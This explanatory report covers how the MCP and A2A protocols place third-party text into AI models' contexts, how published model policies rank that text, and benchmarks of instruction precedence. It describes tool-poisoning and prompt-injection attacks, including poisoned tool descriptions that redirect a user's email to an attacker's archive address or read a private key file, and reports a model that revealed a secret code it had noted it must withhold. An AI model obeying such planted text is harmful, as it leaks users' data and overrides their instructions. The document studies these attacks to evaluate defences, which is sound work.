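# Testing whether AI models put their principals' instructions above text delivered by MCP and A2A

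## How MCP and A2A put other parties' text in front of a model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools such as databases, calendars and mail services. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, is an open standard that lets one AI agent hand work to another. An agent is a program in which a model chooses its own next steps. The main MCP software kits are now downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), and more than 150 organisations support A2A, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation has housed both projects since August 2026.

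A language model reads all the text for a task as one long sequence, called its context. Some of that text comes from the model's principals, the parties whose instructions it is meant to follow, usually the developer who deploys it and the user who talks to it. MCP and A2A add text from other parties. Most of this text is harmless, and much of it is necessary, since a model cannot use a mail tool without reading what inputs it takes. But it can also contain instructions, which may conflict with those of the principals. Precedence refers to which of two conflicting instructions the model follows.

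Chat models receive their context in labelled segments. The usual role labels are *system* for the developer's standing instructions, *user* for the person in the conversation, *assistant* for the model's own earlier output, and *tool* for tool results. Developers train models to treat these labels differently, so a text's label may matter as much as its wording. Neither protocol specifies which label outside text gets, so that choice falls to the host, the application that runs the model, connects it to MCP servers or remote agents, and assembles the context.

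### One MCP exchange

Suppose a user wants an assistant to send an email, and the assistant's mail tool comes from an MCP server, a program (often a third party's) that offers tools to the host.

The host first connects to a server. Older versions of MCP opened with a handshake and a session identifier. The version of 28 July 2026 dropped both, and each request now carries its own version number and client identity. An "MCP session" is therefore only a stretch of work inside the host, which the protocol doesn't record. The host may also ask the server to describe itself before doing anything else, and the reply can contain the first outside text. It has an optional field for natural-language guidance written by the server's author, and the MCP schema gives a system prompt as an example of where a host might put this guidance. A host that does so puts a third party's text under the label that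 normally marks the developer's.

Next the host requests the tool list. In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the parameters, each of which can have its own description. The server's author writes all of this text. The host typically loads it into the context before the user has typed anything, and the model then reads it at every turn, whether or not it calls the tool. The protocol's schema compares a tool description to a hint, but authors also put working directions there, and the maintainers encourage this. For example, a server that keeps shopping baskets should state in the description how long a basket lasts, so that the model can take this into account. If the server notifies the host that the list has changed, the host fetches it again, so the model may read a different description from the one somebody reviewed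 earlier.

Where the tool list appears in the model's context depends on the host. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks through tool descriptions, puts the whole list into a system prompt otherwise taken unmodified from an open-source MCP implementation. MCP's own format for requests to a model keeps the system prompt, messages and tool list separate. (This format is part of sampling, a feature that lets a server ask the host to run the model on its behalf. The maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026, but it will keep working for at least a year.) The same sentence by the same author can therefore be in the system prompt in one setup and in a separate tool list in the other. If a model obeys it in the first and ignores it in the second, the cause may be the placement rather than the author, and researchers who used only one setup could not distinguish the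 two. Even a separate list is converted into text for the model, at a place which the model's provider chooses and an outside tester may not see.

The user's request then arrives under the user label. The model answers with a tool call, which the host records under the assistant label and passes to the server. The maintainers recommend, but do not require, giving a person the chance to refuse the call.

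The server sends back a result, and the host shows it to the model. The server's program writes the wrapping, but if the tool reads an inbox or a web page, the text inside comes from whoever sent the email or wrote the page. Many model interfaces have a tool role for such material, but MCP's message format has only user and assistant roles. In the schema's example, a tool's weather reports sit inside a user message, with an inner marker that distinguishes them from the user's own words. Error reports, which are meant to change what the model does next, reach it the same way. Hosts should pass them on so that the model can correct its call and try again.

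Users routinely give a host tools from several servers at once, which complicates these problems. A blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026) concludes that the risk depends on the whole session and cannot be assessed server by server. The MCPTox tests depend on a tool description from one party steering the model's use of legitimate tools from another.

### One A2A exchange

MCP connects a model to tools, and A2A connects it to other agents. An orchestrator is an agent that chooses remote agents, gives them tasks and receives their results. Ghumare explains that the orchestrator cannot see a remote agent's tools, memory or underlying model, and works from a public description, a task number and a series of progress reports.

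The remote agent's operator writes its public description, the agent card, and publishes it at a fixed path on the agent's domain. An orchestrator can also get cards from a registry or from its own configuration. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the card's contents as a name, a description, the agent's addresses and, for each skill, a further description with keywords and optional sample prompts.

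The orchestrator's model reads some or all of this when it decides where to send the work, before any task exists. In Google's *Multi-Agent Systems with Agent2Agent*, a tutorial for developers, a host agent uses the cards to tell remote agents apart. A remote agent's operator has an interest in whether it is chosen, so Ghumare calls a card's sample prompts "closer to product copy than to documentation". The role label on the card's text again depends on how the developer built the host. One developer might paste the cards into the system prompt. Another might present each remote agent as a tool, with the card's description as the tool description, and a third might have the model search a registry and read the cards as tool results.

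The orchestrator then sends a message, which may start a task. Its model usually writes the message from the user's request. In A2A such a message has the role "user". Google Cloud defines this role as marking a message from the client to the server, and in the A2A Project's *Key Concepts in A2A* the client may be an application, a service or another AI agent. The role therefore indicates the message's direction, but does not show that a person wrote it or that anyone with authority approved it. The sample server code in Ghumare's guide extracts the text from the message and passes it to the agent. If the agent's framework then puts that text under its model's own user label, machine-written text appears where the model would otherwise find a person's request.

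The remote agent can answer outright, report progress, or stop and ask for more input. Its replies have the A2A role "agent". The orchestrator's model may read them while the task is still open, perhaps under the tool label if the host treats remote agents as tools. The finished output is an artifact, which can hold text, files or structured data and may have a name and description. The remote agent produces all of this, and the orchestrator can show it to the user or send it to the next agent.

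Once agents pass text along, it becomes hard to trace who wrote it. In Google's tutorial, one agent fetches issues and proposed changes from GitHub, the code-sharing site, through an MCP server. A second agent turns them into a report, and a third emails the report. The first agent has instructions to hand over the raw data without summarising it. A stranger's comment on a GitHub issue can therefore keep the same wording while its label changes at each step. It can enter the system as an MCP tool result, leave the first agent as a reply to the orchestrator, and reach the second agent inside a task message with the A2A role "user".

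Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, an evaluation of agents that work together over such protocols, put the underlying distinction in a formula. Let *x* be something an agent receives, such as a card, a message or an artifact, and let *a* be an action that another agent might take on the strength of it. Then

Auth(*x*, *a*) = Valid(*x*) ∧ Allowed(*x*, *a*)

where ∧ means "and". Validity covers identity, format and the rules of the exchange. Whether the action is allowed depends on the roles and the scope of the task. A service might send a correctly formed and authenticated message stating that a payment has approval, when the service has no power to approve payments. The first term is then true and the second false, so the use of the message is unauthorised. Signatures, credentials and schemas can settle the first term. The second falls to the receiving model, or to whatever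 checks the developer has built around it.

### The instruction hierarchy and attacks on it

An instruction hierarchy ranks sources of instructions by authority. The idea in its present form comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024), an OpenAI paper that proposed training models to rank system messages above user messages and both above tool outputs, and to disregard a lower-ranked instruction where it conflicts with a higher one. Model developers have since published their own rankings. MCP and A2A complicate any such scheme because ranking text by its label can give a different result from ranking it by its author. For example, a tool description in the system prompt has the highest rank by label, even though another party with little authority wrote it.

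Prompt injection means placing instructions in content a model reads so that it acts on them without its principals' consent. Soon after A2A appeared, Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025) warned in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* that the descriptions agents exchange could carry such instructions. Tool poisoning, a term Wang and colleagues credit to the security company Invariant Labs, is prompt injection placed in a tool's description or other metadata. It differs from injection through tool results mainly in timing. An instruction planted on a web page has no effect until a tool fetches the page, whereas one in a tool description enters the model's context as soon as the host loads the tool list. It can then redirect the model's use of other tools even if the poisoned tool never runs.

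These definitions depend on consent. A model that ignored every direction in tool descriptions would be useless, and a developer who connects a mail server presumably wants the model to follow its description of how to format an address. But the developer has not agreed to let a tool description determine who receives the mail.

### What a test of precedence needs

Most studies of these attacks report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attacker achieved the aim the study defined. A high ASR doesn't prove that the model ranks tool text above its user's instructions, as the invented case below shows.

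Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a sales summary to Ana. The mail tool comes from a trusted server, and a second server supplies a tool with a poisoned description. In one version of the test, the description contains an instruction to copy every outgoing email to an archive address. In the other, the instruction is to send the email to the archive address instead of to Ana. If the model complies with the first description in 90 of 100 trials, the attack success rate (ASR) is 90%, and the breach may be serious because a stranger now has the sales figures. But Ana still receives her email in every trial. The model could follow both instructions, so the result is compatible with several quite different ways of treating tool text.

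| How the model treats instructions in tool text | Recipients when the text asks for a copy | Recipients when the text asks for a substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys them unless they conflict with the user | Ana and the archive | Ana |
| Ranks them above the user | Ana and the archive | The archive |
| Obeys whichever instruction comes last in the context | Ana and the archive | Depends on the order |
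| Ignores them | Ana | Ana |

Only the substitution separates a model that ranks its user first from one that ranks tool text first. The first version is still worth running as a security test, because a user who names only Ana seems to have implicitly ruled out copies to anyone else. But the model has to infer that prohibition, so a failure could just as easily come from a poor inference as from a wrong ranking. In some MCPTox cases, the description adds an unrelated action, such as reading a private key file, and in others it substitutes a different email recipient.

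A trial must meet four requirements to be evidence about precedence. First, the model must see both instructions. A host may leave out a server's guidance or shorten its descriptions, and a model that doesn't call a tool never sees an instruction planted in the tool's result. In such trials the model follows the user's instruction, but this isn't evidence that it put that instruction above the other.

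The test must also make it impossible for the model to obey both the user and the tool description. In the email case, the tool should accept only one recipient and the user should ask for only one message, because otherwise the model can obey both by emailing two addresses. The two should give conflicting instructions rather than conflicting facts. If the description states that Ana's address has changed, a model that writes to the new address may be trying to do what the user asked, using false information.

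Some attacks with a high ASR involve no conflict between instructions. *A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a security benchmark for A2A, includes a task in which an agent has to pick the genuine agent card from a set that also holds ten altered versions, and any wrong pick counts as a success for the attacker. In another of its attacks, the adversary overloads the service by leaving too many tasks waiting for input. An ASR of 100% on either attack would expose a real weakness, but it wouldn't measure whose instructions the model puts first.

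The third requirement is a control case, the same task without the conflicting text, which shows what the model does anyway. Suppose the archive address appears among the mail tool's examples, and the model writes to it in 30 of 100 control trials. If it does so in 35 of 100 trials with the planted instruction, the instruction accounts for about five of those 35 percentage points. Liu and colleagues based their whole evaluation on such comparisons. Each of their 975 pairs consists of a malicious and a benign task that have the same user goal, starting state, roles and tools, but differ in one property that the attacker controls.

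Finally, the study must record each text's role label, its position relative to the other text, and how the host inserted it. The third row of the table shows why. A model that follows the last instruction it reads will seem to favor its user when the tool list comes first in the context, and to favor the tool's text when a tool result comes after the request. Without this record, a reader would wrongly attribute the model's behavior to the authority of the text's source instead of the order of the texts.

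Counting the results takes care even when all four conditions hold. If the model writes to Ana in 55 of 100 trials with the substitution, writes to the archive in 25 and sends nothing in 20, the compliance rate (the share of conflict trials in which the model upheld the higher-priority instruction) is 55% and the ASR is 25%. Neither figure can be worked out from the other. Studies also divide by different totals. Wang and colleagues exclude invalid outputs from the denominator, so 30 successes in 100 trials, 40 of which produced nothing usable, would be reported as 50% rather than 30%. They also count an attack as failed when the poisoned description influences the model but the model calls the poisoned tool itself instead of a legitimate one. That rule is sensible for a benchmark of stealthy attacks, but anyone studying precedence would find that some of the recorded failures are cases in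 which the model did act on the planted text.

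## What the published rules say about whose text counts

Judging a model's choice to be wrong requires a standard for what the model should have done. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long account of how they want their models to behave, and the MCP and A2A projects advise the people who build hosts. The two companies largely agree that instructions in tool results carry no authority of their own, but the authority of tool descriptions is much less clear.

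### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave (OpenAI, 2025). The October 2025 version ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Root rules are at the top. They come from the Spec itself, and nobody can override them. System instructions from OpenAI rank next, followed by developer instructions, user instructions, and guidelines, which are defaults that even hints in the context can override. The lowest level, "No Authority", covers the model's own earlier messages, tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text in any other message.

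To apply this ranking, the model is supposed to first gather candidate instructions from the Spec and from the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages, and give each the level of the message it came from. It then drops any candidate that conflicts with the wording or evident intent of a higher-level one, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. Instructions in a tool result become candidates only if a higher-level instruction has delegated authority to them.

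The rule about later messages matters for the recency problem in the email example, because OpenAI intends a model to follow the second of two contradictory user messages but not to follow a tool result just because it came last.

OpenAI's definition of quoted text includes anything in quotation marks, JSON, XML or YAML, so an instruction inside a JSON block in the developer's own message has no more authority than one on a web page. Delegation can give quoted text limited authority. In one of the Spec's examples, a shop's developer pastes in a customer's communication preferences and tells the model to use them only for style. The preferences ask for a thank-you line at the end of each reply and for shipping discounts on demand. The correct response includes the thank-you line and refuses the discount.

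Delegation can also be implicit. A user who asks a coding assistant to build a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's README file. Here OpenAI asks the model to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low risk, and ask about those that may be intended but could do serious damage. In other cases it should make its best guess and flag the assumption prominently. Even an explicit order to follow a page doesn't cover everything on it. In another example, the model should stop and ask when a user tells it to carry out the security steps on a company wiki and one of them, added by an attacker, turns off two-factor authentication.

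The ranking has no separate entry for other AI agents, so their text has the authority of whatever role label the host gives it. A remote agent's reply has no authority if the host presents it as a tool message, but it would have a user's authority if a framework put it under the user label, as can happen with A2A task messages. OpenAI defines the user role as covering end users' input but also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". The Spec also requires a model that delegates work to make sure that sub-agents and third parties keep to the scope its user agreed to.

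### The October 2026 reorganisation

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision of the Model Spec in December 2025, and OpenAI revised it again in August 2026. A larger change came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version built around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the chain of command as updated and places it under the value of faithfulness to human intent. The update seems not to have changed the ranking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged".

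Some of the changes he lists do bear on protocol-delivered text. Manipulation by third parties is now one of three named sources of risk, whereas the older version mentioned it only as one way a model might end up pursuing the wrong goal. Under a new note, the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act, as an orchestrator could by handing the act to a remote agent. OpenAI also moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.

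The new version has a section on context, which covers tool results as well as memories and files. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, preferences that a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same level or above. One example there involves an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. The email case is similar when a tool description states that Ana's address has changed, and OpenAI probably wants the model to ask then too. A study that scored only "wrote to Ana" and "wrote to the archive" would have no category for asking.

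These rules state how OpenAI intends its models to behave, which may differ from what the models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of current behavior, and says training can lag behind revisions. The company also notes that its compliance scores slightly disadvantage older models, because it grades them against newer policies. An outside study has the same problem if it doesn't state which version of the Spec it used.

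### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) lists three main principals for Anthropic's Claude models: Anthropic, "operators" (the developers who build on its platform) and users. Claude should also give weight to the interests of third parties, but that doesn't entitle them to give it instructions.

Under the constitution, tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains a request, Claude should take into account that the email contains the request when it works out what the user wants.

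Whether another AI agent is a principal depends on its role in the exchange. When one instance of Claude directs others as sub-agents, it is their operator or user, and what they send back is conversational input. An agent that negotiates for the other side of a deal is not a principal. Applied to A2A, this suggests that a remote agent can take instructions from the task message it receives, but the orchestrator can't take instructions from the artifact that comes back. The Model Spec gives the same result only if the host chooses the right labels.

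The constitution is harder to turn into a scoring key because Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivated judgment to strict rules, though they concede that clear rules make violations easier to identify. They also allow for further guidelines on matters such as tool integrations, some of which Anthropic may use in training without publishing widely. Sending an email to a stranger instead of to Ana is wrong under either company's document, so these difficulties hardly matter for the substituted recipient. In less blatant cases, an outside tester may not have the whole standard.

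### What the protocols tell hosts to trust

The November 2025 MCP specification requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Annotations are short machine-readable labels, such as one marking a tool as read-only. The specification's general principles apply the same caution to "descriptions of tool behavior", with annotations as an example. A natural reading of that phrase includes a tool's plain-language description.

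The principles also require a host to get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, which is firmer than the recommendation that accompanies the tool format. But by Model Context Protocol's own account, the protocol can't enforce any of the principles. A Model Context Protocol blog post from March 2026 suggested that a host might automatically approve a read-only tool from a trusted server.

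In this advice, "trusted" mostly concerns whether the host should believe a server's claim that its tool only reads data. Whether a trusted server may also give the model instructions is a separate question. A well-known company's mail server could describe its tool accurately and still have no authority to choose who gets the mail. The advice is also addressed to hosts, and a host that distrusts a server has no standard label for telling the model so.

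The A2A specification treats trust largely as a matter of identity, with signatures for agent cards and credentials for requests. The project's sample code comes with a broader warning that developers should treat any agent outside their direct control as potentially untrusted, along with its card, messages, artifacts and task statuses. It adds that a card's description could carry a prompt injection if a developer pastes it into a model's prompt. Because the warning is based on who controls the agent, it would apply even to an agent with a good reputation.

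### The disputed standing of tool descriptions

A tool description doesn't fit neatly into any of these schemes, because the model has to act on a third party's text to use the tool. At least three positions on how much authority the description has are defensible, and they can be compared on three instructions that a mail tool's description might contain. The first sets the date format for the tool's own "send later" field. The second is to run the same server's logging tool before using another server's calendar. The third is to send the email to an archive address instead of to Ana.

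| Instruction in the description | Inherited authority | Untrusted data | Own tool only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date format for the tool's own field | Follow | Use as a fact about the tool | Follow |
| Run the logging tool before using the calendar | Follow | Ignore, unless the user's task needs it | Ignore |
| Send to the archive instead of to Ana | Follow, against the user's request | Ignore | Unclear: the recipient is one of the tool's inputs |

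On one view, a tool description inherits the authority of the developer who connected the server. The Model Spec offers some support for this, since OpenAI expects a system or developer message to list the available tools with their documentation, and text in a message normally has that message's level of authority. There is also a common-sense argument that a developer who pastes a manual into the system prompt has adopted it and could have read it first, whereas nobody can read an email that arrives mid-task before the task starts.

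Inheritance gives the wrong result in the recipient example. Developers outrank users, so the planted instruction would override the user's own request, and the model would be right to write to the archive. A defender of inheritance can reply that no developer intends this, and that the Spec tells models to respect intent as well as wording and to check with the user when the origin of an instruction is unclear. That reply works, but it requires the model to consider who wrote the text, which inheritance was supposed to make unnecessary. The adoption argument is also weak in practice, because a server can change its descriptions after the developer has reviewed them, and in many products the user adds the server.

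**Untrusted data.** Here the description has no authority, and the model uses it only as information. The model still follows the date format because the user wants the email to go out at a certain time and the tool accepts only that format. The Spec can support this position too, since MCP servers send their tool lists as JSON, and text in JSON has no authority by default. Oddly, the same sentence could then have a developer's authority if the host rewrites the list as plain prose, but none if the host pastes in the JSON unchanged.

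The main objection to this view is that an attacker can rephrase an order as a fact. An attacker might write in a tool description that mail to Ana will bounce unless it goes through the archive address. That gives no instruction, but a model that believes it may do what the attacker wants. The danger therefore remains, though it now depends on what the model believes rather than what it obeys. The view also gets some deployments wrong, because many developers write their own MCP servers, and a developer who puts "never send to more than fifty people" in a tool description means it as a rule.

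On the middle view, connecting a tool delegates limited authority, much as the shop's developer let the customer's preferences govern style and nothing else. The model should follow a tool's description only on how to use that tool. It should therefore follow the date format but not the rule about the calendar, which is the kind of cross-tool steering that MCPTox tests.

Taken literally, though, this view doesn't exclude the change of recipient, because the recipient is an input to the mail tool and choosing it is part of using that tool. The view also has to separate the form of an input from its content, so that a description may set how Ana's address is written but not whether the mail goes to Ana. Limiting a description to its own tool is also sometimes too strict, because some tools depend on others. For example, a model may have to run a search to get the file number that a second tool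 needs, and a description can legitimately explain this.

With that repair, the middle view seems the best of the three, and it agrees with the untrusted-data view on what the model should do in all three cases. The date format is then a useful control, since a model that ignores it fails the task under any view. The substituted recipient is the best test, because only the most literal version of inheritance justifies it. The calendar rule is much less suitable, because a benchmark that counts obedience to it as a failure takes a side in the dispute. Readers of such a benchmark need to know which side it takes.

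### Instructions and data in one message

All three positions assume that someone can pick out the instructions in a text. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, argue that whether a text counts as an instruction depends on the rest of the context. In their example, a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and the inbox contains an email from an outsider asking when the next model will be released. If the user asks for a summary of new mail, the email is only data to report, but if the user asks the model to answer new mail, the same email implies an instruction to reveal the date, which conflicts with the system prompt.

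They give each message *m* in a context *C* an instruction part ψ<sub>I</sub>(*m*, *C*), which may be empty, and a data part ψ<sub>D</sub>(*m*, *C*). Each message also has a privilege level ℓ, with

system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

where ≻ means "outranks". Let *I*(*C*) be the set of all the non-empty instruction parts, each with the level of its message. The instructions the model should act on are then

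*A*(*C*) = *I*(*C*) \ { *i* ∈ *I*(*C*) : some *j* ∈ *I*(*C*) has ℓ(*j*) ≻ ℓ(*i*) and conflicts with *i* }

In words, take every instruction and strike out each one that conflicts with something of higher rank.

None of the four levels is for tool descriptions, so anyone who applies the formula has to choose one. The date format applies at any level because nothing conflicts with it. The recipient depends on the level chosen, because the description overrides the user's request at system level but is overridden by it at tool level. Inherited authority amounts to a claim about ℓ, while the other two views are claims about ψ<sub>I</sub>, or how much of the description counts as an instruction.

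The calendar rule doesn't contradict anything the user has said, so if conflict meant only contradiction, the rule would still apply even at the lowest level. Kariyappa and Suh define conflict more widely, to include any action outside the scope that higher-ranked principals have authorised. Under that definition, the rule applies only if a request to email Ana also authorises running a logging tool. A study using this definition would count a secret copy to the archive as a violation of the hierarchy, while a study that counts only incompatible instructions as conflicts would not, so their failure rates are not comparable.

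The formula also doesn't resolve the conflict when two servers' descriptions give opposite rules about the same tool. Neither description outranks the other, so both stay active. OpenAI's tie-break in favor of the later message can't settle it if the host loads all the descriptions in one block.

Even when the levels are fixed, a model can rank instructions correctly and still act wrongly. Kariyappa and Suh distinguish between a model that misses a relevant instruction, one that resolves the conflict wrongly, and one that resolves it correctly but then acts otherwise. They tell these failures apart by reading the reasoning trace that the model writes before it answers. In one trial, the model wrote in its trace that the reply must not contain a secret code, then included the code anyway. A tester who saw only the final tool call would record that as a failure of precedence. The trace is also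 imperfect evidence, and Kariyappa and Suh do not treat it as an infallible record of how the model produced its answer.

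## Controlled experiments that set one source against another

Two studies from July 2026 come closest to measuring how models rank the sources of their instructions. One moves the same rules between parts of a coding agent's context and records which placement takes precedence. The other puts conflicting instructions in user messages and tool results, and counts how often models do what the higher-ranked party wanted. Together they cover tool descriptions and tool results, two of the channels that carry text delivered by protocols, though neither study is specifically about MCP or A2A.

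### The same rule in five places

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, compares five places where a coding agent finds instructions. Three are the system prompt, the user's current request and the tool description. The other two, which are particular to such agents, are project files and skill descriptions. A project file, such as CLAUDE.md, records a project's conventions. A skill is a reusable set of directions for one kind of job, and its description specifies when the agent should use it and what rules to follow.

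Most of the benchmark measures how often agents follow rules that nothing opposes, but a smaller pilot experiment from April 2026 tests what happens when rules in two of the five places conflict. Huang and colleagues wrote four pairs of incompatible style rules. In an invented example, one rule might require single quotation marks in the code and the other double. In one run, the single-quote rule is in the system prompt and the double-quote rule is in a tool description. Another run swaps the two rules, using the same task in a fresh session.

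Much like a control case, the swap accounts for the model's own habits. A model that already prefers double quotes will seem to favor the tool description in the first run and the system prompt in the second, so the habit cancels out over the two runs. A program scored every outcome, so the results don't depend on a second model's judgment.

The pilot covered nine model builds, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which were already somewhat old when the paper appeared. Of the 916 runs, 458 in each direction, 27 ended in errors and 889 had a clear winner. Huang and colleagues ranked the five places by wins within each build, then averaged the ranks across builds. System prompts, project files and user instructions tied with an average rank of 2.22, ahead of tool descriptions at 3.78 and skill descriptions at 4.56. The first three would have averaged exactly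 2 if they had taken the top three positions in every build, so the division between them and the other two is fairly sharp.

The three-way tie is a little surprising, since the usual instruction hierarchy puts system prompts above users. It also counts against the idea that models simply follow whatever comes last in the context, because the user instruction comes last and should then have ranked above the other two.

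Models followed tool descriptions much more often when nothing opposed them. In the main benchmark, 12 models followed the rules in tool descriptions 83.1% of the time, compared with 73.6% for rules in system prompts. The rules differed between locations, so the gap may come from the rules themselves. Tool descriptions usually lose in a direct conflict, but a study that measured only how readily models follow them would have ranked them near the top.

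### From wins to strengths

Average ranks don't show how lopsided the contests were, so Huang and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 889 outcomes. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe the setting as one in which somebody wants to rank items from pairwise comparisons with two possible outcomes. Chess ratings rest on nearly the same idea. Each item *i* has a strength θ<sub>i</sub>, and the probability that it beats item *j* is

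P(*i* beats *j*) = e<sup>θ<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>θ<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>θ<sub>j</sub></sup>) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

Only the difference between two strengths matters, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes, so adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. Huang and colleagues choose one set of values by making the strengths sum to zero. Their estimates are +0.65 for project files, +0.60 for user instructions, +0.57 for system prompts, −0.53 for tool descriptions and −1.29 for skill descriptions.

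When a user and a tool description give opposite style rules, the difference in strength is 0.60 − (−0.53) = 1.13. Since e<sup>−1.13</sup> is about 0.32, the model follows the user's rule with probability 1/1.32, or about 76%. It follows the tool description the other 24% of the time, which is a lot for a text that has no authority over the user's style on either the untrusted-data view or the own-tool view. Between a system prompt and a user instruction, the difference is only 0.03, so the model is almost equally likely to follow either.

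Under the formula, the odds in two contests also determine the odds in a third. The user has odds of about 3.1 to 1 of beating the tool description, which has odds of about 2.1 to 1 of beating the skill description. Multiplying them gives the user odds of 6.6 to 1 of beating the skill description, or an 87% chance. The formula has to predict this figure even if the direct contests between those two went differently. Because it gives each source a single strength, it couldn't represent a language model whose preferences ran in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

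The pooled order is quite stable. Huang and colleagues resampled the builds and the rule pairs 10,000 times, and the full order (the three leaders, then tool descriptions, then skill descriptions) appeared in 9,652 of the resamples. It also held when they left out any one build or any one pair of rules. When they fitted each build separately, however, only six of the nine reproduced the full order. This may be partly because there was little data for each build. Five places make ten possible match-ups, so 889 outcomes spread evenly over nine builds would leave about ten per match-up in each build. Huang and colleagues treat the order as a tendency across builds rather than a universal hierarchy.

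Four pairs of style rules are also a narrow basis for a general ranking. The runs in one direction always came before those in the other, so any change in a provider's service between them would have affected one direction more.

The result is also hard to read as a ranking of authority because a rule about the style of the agent's code is slightly out of place in a tool description, which is meant to explain the tool. A model that applies a tool description only to that tool would ignore such a rule as out of scope, even if it would have deferred to the same description about the tool's inputs. Tool descriptions might therefore prevail more often in conflicts over how to use the tool, which are the conflicts an attacker would most like to win.

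### Source, position and role label

Moving a rule from the system prompt to a tool description also changes its position and often its role label. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tried to separate these effects. They kept each instruction's wording fixed and varied how it reached the model, across 14 open-weight models and almost 1.9 million replies. The instructions conflicted over harmless matters, such as which of several equivalent tools to call first or how to capitalise data field names, and no reply could satisfy both instructions.

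The order of conflicting instructions strongly affected which one a model followed, but the effect differed between model families. When user instructions, tool results and saved notes appeared in varying order, Alibaba's Qwen 3 models followed the later of two conflicting items 69% to 89% of the time. They followed a developer's rule, placed first in the system message, in only 6% to 17% of its conflicts with later text. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed the developer's rule in 63% and 76% of such conflicts. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developers above users, which probably explains some of the difference, though the two families also have different chat formats.

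Those percentages leave out replies that followed neither instruction. When all usable replies are counted, the rate at which the smaller gpt-oss model followed the developer's rule falls from 63% to 35%, because it often took no action.

The recency explanation that Huang and colleagues reject for their pooled results therefore seems roughly right for Qwen 3. Laddha and colleagues, however, varied the order of the instructions. Theirs is about the cleanest available comparison of a user with a tool result, because the two instructions are incompatible and neither is harmful. The user's instruction beat the tool result in 69% of decided replies from the larger gpt-oss model. With its reasoning switched off, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model showed almost no ranking, favoring the user in 53% of decided replies.

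Which of two conflicting instructions a model follows also depends on whether they share a message. When they did, every model followed the first one between 72% and 95% of the time. That rate fell by 20 to 61 percentage points when the instructions came in separate messages. If an MCP host loads several servers' tool descriptions as one block, and two servers give opposite rules about the same tool, the model might favor the rule from the server listed first. However, Laddha and colleagues tested single lines of text, not tool lists.

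They also tested whether a ranking built from pairs predicts what happens when three or five instructions conflict at once, which is closer to a real host's situation. Adding a strength for each source, much as in the Bradley–Terry model, improved the forecasts for both gpt-oss models and for 10 of 14 combinations of a Qwen 3.5 model and a reasoning setting, but for only 3 of 10 with Qwen 3. Knowing whether an instruction came before or after the task helped in every case. The strengths from Harness-IF don't include this information, so they may be a poor guide to a context in which all five places give different rules.

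Role labels may also explain part of the tie at the top of the Harness-IF ranking. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, put the project file in a user message ahead of the request. If the software in the Harness-IF pilot did the same, project files and user instructions had the same role label, and their tie may show only that models treat two user messages alike.

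Xu and Wu's own experiment used more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They built 40 small Python projects in which the project file asked for one convention and the existing code followed another, such as printing messages versus logging them. When asked to add a feature, the agents followed the project file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Xu and Wu attribute this result to the instruction hierarchy, since the model sees the code only as the output of a file-reading tool.

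That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the model ranks instructions in tool results below other instructions, because existing code isn't an instruction. A new employee who found a written rule and some old code that broke it might also follow the rule. Xu and Wu got a more informative result when they added a sentence to the user's own settings file saying that agents should follow the code where it disagrees with the documentation. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices. So agents can follow text they normally wouldn't once a principal tells them to, which is how delegation is supposed to work under OpenAI's Model Spec.

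### Users against tool results

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the AI security company HiddenLayer measure how often models uphold a fixed instruction hierarchy. In the system-over-user track, the system prompt states a rule and the user asks for something that breaks it. In the user-over-tool track, the user sets an ordinary task, such as summarising recent emails, and the tool result needed for the task also contains an instruction.

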